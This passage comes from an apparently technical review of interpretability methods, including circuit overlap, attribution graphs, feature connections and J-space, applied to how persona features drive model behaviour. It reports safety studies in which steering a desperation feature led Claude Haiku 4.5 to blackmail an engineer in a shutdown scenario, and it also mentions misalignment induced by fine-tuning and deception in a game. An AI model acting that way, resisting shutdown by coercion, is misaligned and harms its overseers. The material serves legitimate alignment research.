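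The category circuit was much larger than the others, which may explain why it could do part of their work. Directional overlap measures, such as the share of one circuit that lies within the other, reproduced some of this asymmetry but also overstated the similarity of several unrelated pairs.

Which components two circuits share matters as well as how many. An automatic method found a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model must work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The circuit contained at least 90% of the components that researchers had identified by hand, but its faithfulness was zero. In another task, a circuit that overlapped heavily with the best available one performed poorly, probably because it lacked a single connection from the input to the first MLP. Conversely, the circuits for two persona behaviours could overlap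 only modestly but still share the one component on which both behaviours depend.

The evidence is firmer when overlap and transfer agree. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) reports both for grammar and arithmetic tasks in five models, using circuits made up of the top 2.5% of edges. The grammar and arithmetic circuits had little in common, and neither group's circuits worked well on the other's tasks. Clustering the tasks by how well their circuits transferred gave broadly the same groups in all five models. A similar result for advice and stated goals would be strong evidence for separate circuits. However, a branching network would also show low transfer, so a researcher would still have to transplant values to rule out a shared stretch.

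### The choice of unit

In a transformer, a researcher has to decide whether a component is a whole attention head or MLP block, a single neuron, or a feature from a sparse autoencoder. This choice can reverse the result. Suppose the three separate components in the common-trigger network are groups of neurons in the same MLP block. Knocking out the whole block removes all three behaviours, just as in the shared network, so the circuits overlap completely when the units are blocks. When the units are neurons, each knockout affects only one behaviour and the circuits don't overlap.

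In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how much this matters in practice. They studied five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, including two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much each unit contributed to the answer and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit was the set of units kept in at least half of its examples. They then zeroed out each circuit and measured the loss of accuracy on all six tasks, using 200 further examples of each.

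When the units were whole heads and MLP blocks, circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. When the units were neurons, the index was at most 0.19 in any model, except between the two sets of science questions, which come from the same benchmark. Removing a task's own circuit then lowered its accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another's. A second way of estimating contributions gave a gap of 5.4 points for whole components and 26.8 for neurons, so the contrast holds under both methods.

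Some of the overlap between whole components is almost unavoidable. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks, so a circuit made of the top 10% has about 24 components. Nearly all of these are MLP blocks (an average of 23.7 for addition), although the model has only 26 MLP blocks. Two circuits that each contain 24 of the same 26 blocks must share at least 22, a Jaccard index of about 85%, whatever the tasks are. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. One of the three attention heads attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text. Li and Subramani suggest that the shared components are general-purpose machinery.

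Earlier researchers took shared components as evidence that two tasks use the same algorithm. Li and Subramani's results make that inference unsafe for whole components, and it would be equally unsafe for persona behaviours. Illegal advice and hostile goals may both depend on the middle-layer MLP blocks, but so do addition and Boolean logic. Resetting a component to its value without the persona feature avoids part of this problem, because it removes only what the persona added and leaves the component's ordinary work intact. It doesn't help when one block carries several separate persona effects.

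Finer units have the opposite problem, because circuits of neurons differ not only between tasks but also between examples of one task. The neurons shared across a task's examples made up, on average, only about 4% of the circuit for any single example (the median across models and tasks), compared with 89% for whole components. A researcher who found no shared neurons between advice and goals might therefore have found almost none between two requests for advice.

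Sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons when Li and Subramani tested them in Gemma 2 2B, even though researchers train the autoencoders to isolate concepts. On average, 17% of an example's circuit belonged to the task's common circuit, against 9% for neurons, and most of the difference came from the addition task. Feature circuits were about as specific to their tasks as neuron circuits and ten times smaller. In the IOI task, 256 features recurred in at least half of the examples, yet removing them left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's top features sharply lowered the probability of the right name. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, and that the features that pick out the name vary between examples. Similarly, features that recur across many malicious answers may represent the format of the conversation rather than anything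 that produces the malice.

There is also no single correct dictionary of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. When they inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, some improved its reconstruction of the model's activity, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others duplicated what the smaller one already had, in finer pieces or new combinations. Leask and colleagues then trained a second autoencoder on the features of a large dictionary, and it broke many of them down further. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts that included science, fame and Germany.

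Larger dictionaries combine concepts because the training rewards using few features at a time. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square", while a dictionary of nine can use a single "blue square" feature. Personas may work the same way. A small dictionary might have one feature for a malicious speaker and others for money and health, so the circuits for bad financial advice and bad medical advice would both include the malicious-speaker feature. A larger dictionary might have one feature for malicious talk about money and another for malicious talk about health, and the two circuits would then share no features, even though the model was the same.

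Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Li and Subramani's results are somewhat reassuring about dictionary size, because quadrupling it hardly changed how often features recurred within a task, although they did not repeat the comparison between tasks. Their two methods of estimating contributions are a greater concern, because the circuits the two methods found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23 for whole components, compared with 0.56 between different tasks under one method. An overlap between two persona behaviours is therefore meaningful only when compared with baselines that use the same unit and method. One baseline is the overlap with an unrelated task such as addition, and the other is the overlap between two sets of prompts for the same behaviour.

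## How does an attribution graph follow a feature forward?

Knockouts, transplants and overlap counts all require a map of what lies between a persona feature and the text the model produces. An attribution graph is such a map for a single prompt. Its nodes include the features that are active while the model processes the prompt, and its arrows show how much each one contributes to later features and to the next token. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic describe the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) and apply it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chat model. They start from a word the model produced and trace its causes backwards, so a researcher who wants to learn what a persona feature does has to read the graph forwards, from the feature to its effects.

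### Building the graph

The features come from a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to predict what an MLP will output from what the MLP reads. Its features can therefore stand in for the MLP, whose nonlinear neurons otherwise make it hard to work out how much an early feature contributes to a later one. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

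$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell} x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the predicted output of the MLP. The JumpReLU function leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero, so few features are active at once. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on average per token.

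The features are an imperfect substitute for the MLPs. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model with their largest dictionary, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts, in a set that excluded easy ones. They therefore make two corrections for each prompt they study. They add back whatever the features failed to reproduce at each layer and token, as a fixed quantity that appears in the graph as an "error node". They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scale factors at their values from the model's own run. These corrections guarantee that the copy reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two compute the answer in the same way.

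With attention frozen, everything between two features is linear, and the arrow from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

The source's activation is $a_s$. The effective weight $w_{s \to t}$ sums every direct route from the source's output to the target's input, either along the residual stream or through attention heads that carry information to another token. Routes that pass through a third feature appear as separate arrows. The values of the incoming arrows add up to the target's total input, and the target is active if that total exceeds its threshold.

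As an example with invented numbers, suppose a chat model is playing a small child and a user asks it a hard question. Four nodes feed the model's "unknown answer" feature, which raises the score of a refusal's first word.

| Source | Activation | Weight | Arrow to "unknown answer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking as a child | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Difficult problem | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Familiar topic | 2.0 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
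| Error node | – | – | 0.3 |

The arrows into the feature add up to 3.0. If the threshold is 2.5, the feature is active at 3.0, and with a weight of 1.5 to the refusal word it contributes 4.5 logits. In this example, the child feature also has a direct arrow of 0.9 to the same word, and all other sources together contribute 0.6.

A real graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They take the absolute size of each arrow and divide it by the total of all arrows into the same target, so that the shares arriving at each node add up to 1. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of these shares, the influence of every node on every other, along paths of all lengths, is

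$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Default pruning keeps the nodes responsible for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, which removes about nine in ten nodes. For a prompt that asked the model to complete an acronym, 55 nodes remained, and features rather than error nodes supplied about 70% of the input to the most important nodes. A looser setting kept 236 nodes and raised the features' share to 87%.

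### Reading forward from a persona feature

The matrix $B$ works in both directions. Its row for the refusal word lists everything that influenced the word, and its column for the child feature lists everything that the feature influenced. In the example, the arrows into "unknown answer" have a total size of 4.0, so the child feature's share is 0.5. The arrows into the refusal word add up to 6.0, of which "unknown answer" supplies 0.75 and the child feature 0.15. The influence of the child feature on the refusal is then

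$$0.75 \times 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.525$$

Most of this (0.375) passes through "unknown answer", and the remaining 0.15 goes straight to the output. Reading the graph forward therefore separates the direct effect from the effect that depends on later computation, at least for one word.

Reading forward also needs some care that reading backward does not. The matrix discards signs, so the researcher has to check the signed arrows to tell whether the persona strengthens a feature or suppresses it. Each node is a feature at one token, so a persona feature that is active throughout a system prompt has many nodes, and the researcher must add their outgoing arrows together. The default pruning is unsuitable because it keeps only what matters for one chosen word. If the child feature also prepared a playful tone for the next sentence, that branch might contribute nothing to the refusal word and would be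 pruned.

To compare two behaviours, a researcher would build a graph for each, list the nodes that the persona feature feeds in both graphs, and check whether setting one of those nodes changes both behaviours. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes the direct effects among active features, error nodes, input tokens and outputs, and lets users set any feature to a chosen value while the model runs.

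### Testing the arrows

Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a hypothesis about the original model. They test it by changing a feature in that model and measuring the effect on later features and the output. They hold attention fixed and usually reverse the feature's sign, because setting it to zero often has too little effect on the output. Since the arrows are linear, suppressing feature A almost inevitably weakens a feature B to which it has a direct arrow. The more informative result is whether a third feature C, which receives its input from B, also changes.

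Some of these tests separated parallel routes to one output. When the research model completed a sentence about the sport that Michael Jordan plays, one group of features responded to the words "plays" and "sport" and another to his name. Suppressing either group greatly lowered the score of "basketball" but had a much smaller effect on the other group. Claude 3.5 Haiku computed 36 + 59 through one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed. If two persona behaviours use separate circuits, suppressing one circuit should likewise change its behaviour and leave the other largely intact.

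Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph agreed well with the measured effect of removing the first, with a rank correlation of 0.72. The graph becomes less reliable as it follows a feature through more layers. Ameisen and colleagues also perturbed the corrected copy and the model in the same way and compared the responses. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over the following layers. A persona feature in the middle of a large model may act through a long chain of later layers, and the graph is least reliable at the end of such a chain.

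Cross-layer features can also shorten a chain artificially. On a prompt about capital cities, a graph with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read. But the per-layer graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other over several layers, and the cross-layer graph did not show this. If the model does reinforce features across layers, a persona that builds up gradually through several shared steps could appear as a single feature with many direct arrows.

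Error nodes can hide a mechanism completely. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a deliberately misspelled request to write malware. Almost all the nodes on the misspelled words were error nodes, which have no incoming arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from. Many jailbreaks also use unusual text, so a persona that appears only under a jailbreak may be hard to trace for the same reason.

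### The preschool student

Isaac Kauvar, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), used an attribution graph to study what happens when a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, replaces the Assistant with another character. The system prompt for Claude 3.5 Haiku was "You are a preschool student. Answer directly.", and the user asked for the square root of 27. The model replied "I don't know!", called it a big maths problem for grown-ups and suggested playing with blocks or colouring. With no system prompt, or with one that made it a graduate student, it answered that the number is irrational and simplifies to $3\sqrt{3}$. So the model could solve the problem, and the persona affected whether it gave the answer.

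The graph contains several steps between the instruction and the refusal. Features for "preschool student" lead to features for children of preschool age, although the prompt contains neither an age nor the word "child". These lead to features for speaking as a child. Some of them are active on passages where a child talks, and others on passages where the Assistant plays a role on request. The role-playing features then strengthen a path to "I don't know".

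A separate feature for problems that are hard to solve feeds the same path. It is also active under the graduate-student prompt, where the model gives the right answer, so difficulty alone does not produce the refusal. The feature is inactive when the user asks for the square root of 25, which the preschool persona answers. When Kauvar strengthened the feature on this question, the preschool persona became more likely to refuse.

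The invented numbers in the table follow the same pattern. Without the child feature, the input to "unknown answer" falls from 3.0 to 1.0, and without the difficulty feature it falls to 1.8. Both values are below the threshold of 2.5, so the refusal needs both features. The actual circuit may combine its inputs differently, but a threshold on their sum is enough to make a behaviour depend on the persona and the topic together. A step after the persona feature combines the persona with the content of the question, and any circuit specific to this behaviour probably begins there.

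Kauvar then steered the model with only the first of the child features, at every token of the prompt. When a user asked its age, the unsteered model replied that it was Claude, an AI created by Anthropic. With 3x steering, it replied, "I'm 5 years old!"

The case connects child features to two different behaviours, professed ignorance of mathematics and a false statement about age. The graph covers only the first. The evidence for the second is a steering result, which doesn't show the path from the features to the reply. A confident statement of age is unlikely to depend on an "unknown answer" path, so whatever the two behaviours share probably lies earlier, between the idea of a preschool student and that of speaking as a child. The network would then branch after the shared part. A graph for the question about age, and a transplant of the role-playing features between the two prompts,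 would test this. Anthropic describes its monthly updates as preliminary, comparable to what a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

Kauvar's comparison between characters can also reveal features that a single graph omits. By default, a graph shows only active features, but the absence of a feature can also explain a reply. In earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic found that features for well-known people and questions with known answers suppress a group of "can't answer" features. If the graduate student's correct answer depends on the same suppression, a graph of that answer alone would omit the "can't answer" features, which the preschool persona strengthens. Ameisen and colleagues also compare pairs of prompts to look for such inactive features.

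A graph also explains only one token. The proposal to play with blocks could have come from the persona, from the refusal the model had just written, or from both. Separating these influences would take further graphs at later tokens, and the computation soon adds up. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) traces only a few selected tokens in each sentence of a model's reasoning, because full graphs of long texts take too much computation.

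### What frozen attention leaves out

In the preschool case, the instruction is in the system prompt and the answer comes several tokens later, so attention heads have to carry information about the persona forward. A graph with frozen attention shows what the heads carried (the OV part) but not why they attended to those tokens (the QK part). In the earlier Aunt Sally example, the graph has a strong arrow from the first "Sally" to the prediction of "Sally", but it doesn't explain why the heads attended to the first "Sally".

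Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill much of this gap. They use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream as a sum of features, both at the token that is looking (the query side) and at the token it may look at (the key side). With activations $a_i$ and directions $v_i$ on the query side, and $b_j$ and $u_j$ on the key side, a head's attention score before the softmax becomes

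$$\sum_{i,j} a_i b_j \, v_i^{T} W_Q^{T} W_K u_j$$

plus terms for biases and for whatever the autoencoders fail to reproduce. Each term measures how much one pair of features raises or lowers the head's attention. For "Sally", the important heads respond to a general interest in names and to a more specific match between features for the names of aunts and uncles.

Kamath and colleagues calculate how much each attention head contributes to an arrow. In a graph of transcoder features this is impractical, because the number of possible routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They therefore place autoencoder features at every layer, so that each arrow crosses only one layer. With this design, however, arrows through the MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

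An attribution graph that omits the QK part can mislead, as the banana example from Kamath and colleagues shows. Claude 3.5 Haiku said yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. The features on the word "banana" that fed the two answers did not clearly explain the difference. The answers differed because one set of heads carried the signal when the colour fitted the object, and another set carried it when the colour did not. When Kamath and colleagues strengthened one "red" feature and weakened one "yellow" feature, only in the query-side input to those heads, the answer changed from yes to no. Two persona behaviours could similarly involve the same features but depend on different heads, and a graph without the heads would then overstate how much the behaviours share.

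Some evidence suggests that attention matters for personas. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain found that early MLPs turn the words describing a persona into richer representations, which middle attention layers then use to shape the answer. This does not show whether the persona changes where those layers attend or only what they copy. Changes in attention may matter less for steering, since Cheng and colleagues found that freezing attention barely weakens the effect of a refusal vector.

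Tokens compete for a head's attention, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find out why a head ignored the alternatives. Their interventions also had to change 3 to 10% of all heads, apparently because later heads compensated when earlier ones stopped attending. When they froze the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough. Because of this compensation, knocking out only a few heads could give misleading results.

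### How graphs vary between prompts

Graphs of a single behaviour can differ from one prompt to the next, as can the neuron circuits that Li and Subramani studied. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, using a method that traces attention directly, without a transcoder. For a head that attends to some token, they split each earlier component's contribution into directions that the head's QK matrix can read. They remove the most important pieces until the head stops attending to that token, then repeat the process on the earlier heads involved.

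Circuits traced with this method for the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B fell into distinct clusters according to prompt format. In GPT-2 the order of the names mattered most, while Pythia's circuits were more sensitive to small changes of wording. When Franco and colleagues gave models the task in four languages, the circuits reused many of the same components, but the signals passing between them were often specific to one language. Comparing persona circuits therefore requires more than one prompt per behaviour.

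The dictionary also adds variation. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the dictionary grew. The researchers therefore group related features by hand, which makes graphs readable but makes the overlap between them partly a matter of judgement. Averaging weights over many prompts reduces the dependence on any single text, but not on the dictionary.

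### Features close to the threshold

Small changes can also switch features on or off, which a graph's arrows do not predict. In the worked example, removing the child feature reduces the input to "unknown answer" by 2.0. The graph predicts that "unknown answer" will fall from 3.0 to 1.0 and that the refusal word's logit will fall by 3.9, including the effect of the direct arrow. But an input of 1.0 is below the threshold, so "unknown answer" switches off and the logit falls by 5.4.

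Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often changing one feature switches others on or off. A feature's margin is the distance its input must move before it switches (0.5 for "unknown answer"). Li mainly studied sparse autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features at each token. In five pairs of autoencoders on adjacent layers of small Pythia models, setting one feature to zero changed which features were active at the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases. Features that switched on or off accounted for 73 to 84% of the total squared change. Reducing a feature by a tenth changed which features were active in 19 to 25% of cases, and multiplying it by four did so in 95 to 99%. Persona steering is often strong, as in the preschool case, so a graph from the unsteered model may be a poor guide to what steering switches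 on.

Li's remedy is to predict the input to every feature at the next layer, including the inactive ones, and then choose the active features again. When one feature was removed, this reduced the typical error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121, where 1 is the error of predicting no change. The correction mattered less for a pair of autoencoders that keep every feature with a positive score, because their features' activations rise from zero without a jump. It reduced their error from 0.075 to 0.022. Anthropic's transcoders give each feature its own threshold, so their features do jump, but one feature switching on does not force another off. Li did not test transcoders of this kind, so the figures may not apply to them.

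However, the corrected graph predicted the model's output less accurately. Li wrote the predicted activations back into Pythia-70M and measured how well they reproduced an intervention's effect on the choice between singular and plural verbs. The average error was 0.285 logits with the correction and 0.146 without it, while predicting no change gave 0.237. When features jump on or off, the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce also changes, and inside the model this cancels much of the jump. Li's test left that part out. So a newly active feature downstream of a persona does not by itself show that the model has begun a new computation, because the feature may already have been just below its cutoff.

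Counts of shared features can be misleading. Li trained autoencoders on the same layers from different random starting points and rewrote the graph of one in terms of the features of another. The translation recovered 85% of the graph (by squared size) when it could use all of the second autoencoder's features, but only 47% when it could use just those active on the prompt. Adding back the tenth of the inactive features closest to the activation cutoff recovered 73% of the missing part. Two behaviours could therefore appear to use separate features when the feature connecting them is active in one graph and just below the cutoff in the other.

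## What do a feature's connections say about what it drives?

An attribution graph describes one prompt and leaves out features that fall even slightly below the graph's cutoff on that prompt. Researchers can also measure a feature's connections across a large body of text to list the later features it usually feeds. For a persona feature, that list gives a first indication of which later features use it.

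### Virtual weights and co-activation

The virtual weights that Elhage and colleagues calculated between components also exist between features. When a feature is active, it adds a writing vector to the residual stream, and a later feature's reading vector determines how much it responds to whatever the stream contains. The virtual weight between a source $s$ and a target $t$ is the dot product of the two. A cross-layer transcoder feature has a separate writing vector for each layer it writes to, so the vectors for all the layers before the target are added together first:

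$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} d_s^{\,\ell}\Big) \cdot e_t$$

Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is what the source writes at layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the target's reading vector, and $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers at which the two features read. The weight is the same for every prompt. If the weight is 0.5 and the source's strength is 4, the source adds 2.0 to the target's input at the same token.

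Raw virtual weights are often misleading. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors cannot all be perpendicular, and almost any two features will have some weight between them. Many of these weights are interference, meaning they do not affect the model's normal behaviour because the two features never fire together. In the 18-layer research model, for example, many of the largest weights of a feature that promotes the names of games connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

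A common correction weights each connection by how often and how strongly the two features are active on the same tokens. Its name is target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

$$V^{\mathrm{TWERA}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighting each token by the target's activation. TWERA therefore estimates how much the source usually contributes to the target when the target is active. TWERA is zero if the two are never active together.

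In an invented example, a malicious-speaker feature has a strength of 4 on 10 of 1,000 tokens and is inactive on the rest.

| Later feature | Virtual weight | Where it is active | Tokens shared with the malicious feature | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess openings | 0.9 | 20 tokens, strength 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Threats | 0.3 | 20 tokens, strength 2 | 5 | 0.3 |
| Insults | 0.1 | 8 tokens, strength 3 | 8 | 0.4 |
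| Safety warnings | −0.8 | 20 tokens, strength 2 | 0 | 0 |

TWERA removes the chess connection, which has the largest raw weight but no effect in ordinary text. The raw weight to insults is only a third of the weight to threats, but TWERA ranks insults higher because the insults feature is active only where the malicious feature is. The ranking depends heavily on co-occurrence, and two features can occur together because an earlier feature activates both.

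The last row shows a more serious problem for personas, which is that TWERA can miss suppression. The malicious feature suppresses safety warnings so strongly that the two are never active together, so TWERA is zero. Suppression could be an important part of how a persona works, since OpenAI found that fine-tuning on bad advice weakened features associated with a helpful assistant. TWERA also leaves out anything that attention heads carry from one token to another, such as the influence of a system prompt that describes a character.

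The corrected list describes ordinary text, but steering can put a model in states that ordinary text doesn't produce. If a researcher adds the malicious feature at a strength of 10 during a conversation about chess, the interference weight of 0.9 adds 9 to the chess feature's input. Some effects of strong steering may therefore come from connections that the model doesn't normally use.

### Features that look alike

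Interpretability researchers usually describe a feature by the texts that activate it most and the words whose scores it raises directly through the unembedding. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner showed that two features can match on both and still have different effects.

They asked a model for the colour of grass in one word. Two of the active features seemed to represent green. Both were in similar middle layers, were active on the same token, had similar passages of code involving the colour as their top examples, and promoted only words related to green. Suppressing feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing feature A changed nothing.

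TWERA suggested why. Feature A mainly fed features for writing hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours in web pages and software. These features predicted the next digits of a code or recognised the syntax for setting a colour. Feature B fed a wider set of features for naming colours in several languages and in code, including one that promotes the word "green". If this explanation is right, suppressing feature A should affect the answer when it is a hex code. When Goel and colleagues asked for the hex value of green and suppressed feature A, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). They don't report whether suppressing feature B also changes the hex code, so the two routes may not be completely separate.

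They then tested whether connections help predict steering effects more generally. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when they suppressed it. One group, from a question about the colour of a sapphire, contained a general colour feature, a feature for the red-green-blue triple used in computing, and a feature for naming the colour blue. Only the last affected the answer.

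Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to have the effect. Goel and colleagues varied the information it received and repeated each ranking with the correct feature in every position, twice per position. They scored the rankings by

$$\text{normalised rank} = \frac{\text{predicted rank} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1}$$

so that 0 means the correct feature always came first and random guessing would average 0.5.

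| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts on which it is most active | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it feeds, ranked by TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The standard descriptions were barely better than guessing, partly because Goel and colleagues deliberately chose features that looked alike. Adding the downstream features helped more than adding the promoted words, but the improvement was modest. In a group of five, a score of 0.355 would put the correct feature between second and third place on average. There were also only ten groups. If they count equally, moving the correct feature from last place to first in one group would lower the average by 0.1, almost the whole difference between the top and bottom rows. Anthropic presents the work as preliminary, and the results support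 only the claim that connections carry some information that the usual descriptions lack.

That claim still matters for persona features, which researchers often choose by reading their descriptions. Most of the features Vetter and colleagues chose this way did not cause misalignment. Those features may feed circuits that recognise or discuss bad behaviour rather than circuits that produce it, but no one has checked their connections.

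### Desperation and blackmail

Goel and colleagues also used connections to choose among several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. In the test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part.

The candidate features had similar top examples and promoted similar words. Most of them fed into features for discussing desperation or describing a willingness to act on it. Only one fed into features that seemed to represent being desperate and acting on it. When Goel and colleagues strengthened that feature, the model resorted to blackmail, which it did not do when they strengthened any of the others.

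This is a better analogue of a persona feature than the green example, because the feature represents a state of the speaker and the behaviour is serious. A feature that is active on villains' speeches could similarly feed circuits for speaking as a villain or for writing about one, so identifying the feature depends partly on which circuits read it. The evidence comes from one case in one scenario, and Goel and colleagues give no blackmail rates. They also didn't test whether the same feature leads to other misbehaviour, such as cheating on a task that the model can't complete. That test would show whether one emotion drives several behaviours, but not whether those behaviours share a computation.

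There is evidence that a single honesty vector can change several behaviours. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) applies the same honesty vector to Llama 3.3 70B in several settings, using two steering methods. In a version of the game *Among Us*, in which hidden impostors win by deceiving the other players, steering only the impostors raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with one method and 80% with the other. In a model that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, steering raised the score on an honesty test from 46.2% to 79.4% and 74.6% with the two methods, both above the 56.3% scored before that fine-tuning.

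The researchers extracted the vector from the aligned model, so whatever responds to it must have remained largely intact after the harmful fine-tuning. But when the model deceives other players or answers questions dishonestly, it writes something different from what it represents as true. One process that reduces this mismatch could explain both results. A malicious persona changes tone, advice and stated goals, which have less in common, so the honesty results are weak evidence about whether one process drives those changes.

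### One representation with many readers

A list of a feature's connections normally covers only one step. A feature could have twenty readers that all feed the same process two layers later, or one reader that feeds twenty separate circuits. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked whether some representations are available to many later computations. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

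They looked for representations of concepts that the model is disposed to put into words. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream at token $t$ would change the final residual stream at that token and every later one $t'$, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{average}_{p,\; t \leq t'} \; \frac{\partial r_L(t')}{\partial r_\ell(t)}$$

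Here $r_\ell(t)$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, $L$ is the final layer and $p$ is the prompt. Multiplying the unembedding matrix by $J_\ell$ gives one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The vector for "France", for example, is the direction that tends to make the model write "France" now or later. The J-space is the set of activations that are combinations of a small number of these vectors, typically no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

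The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many specialised processes. To test for something similar, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model prompts about the capital, language and continent of France. In each prompt, they swapped the strengths of the France and China vectors and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model then gave the capital, language and continent of China.

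The full experiment used countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each and twelve swaps per question. The answer for the swapped-in concept became the most likely output in 76 of 192 trials (40%). Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 (53%). Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words, possibly because the model processes small numbers outside the J-space or because its working representation of them doesn't match the vectors for number words.

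This is a successful transplant in the sense of the earlier worked example, because the same change to an intermediate value altered the results of several later operations, each in the appropriate way. But the operations may still be separate computations, since recalling a capital and recalling a language need only share the representation they read, as in the branching network. A widely readable representation makes that arrangement easy, because a new process needs only to read what is already there. Gurnee and colleagues also report that the J-space vectors connect to more of the model's weights than other vectors do, in both earlier and later layers.

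Much of the causal effect came from a small part of each representation. Gurnee and colleagues tested questions with an unstated middle step, such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, where swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. They built a vector for each middle step without using the J-space, then split it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part typically explained only 10 to 15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space. If persona vectors divide the same way, most of a vector's length could lie in directions that have little effect on the behaviours a researcher wants to trace.

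An emotion can also reach behaviour through a middle step of this kind. Each prompt in one pair showed the model a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, and stated that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad. The model then had to decide whether to repeat or switch. Words such as "repeat" or "switch" appeared in the J-space, depending on the emotion, and swapping these strategies reversed the model's choice in both directions. The prompt named both strategies, so this task is much simpler than blackmail. A similar step may lie between desperation and blackmail, where a graph of the first few readers would miss it.

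### Behaviours that bypass the shared representation

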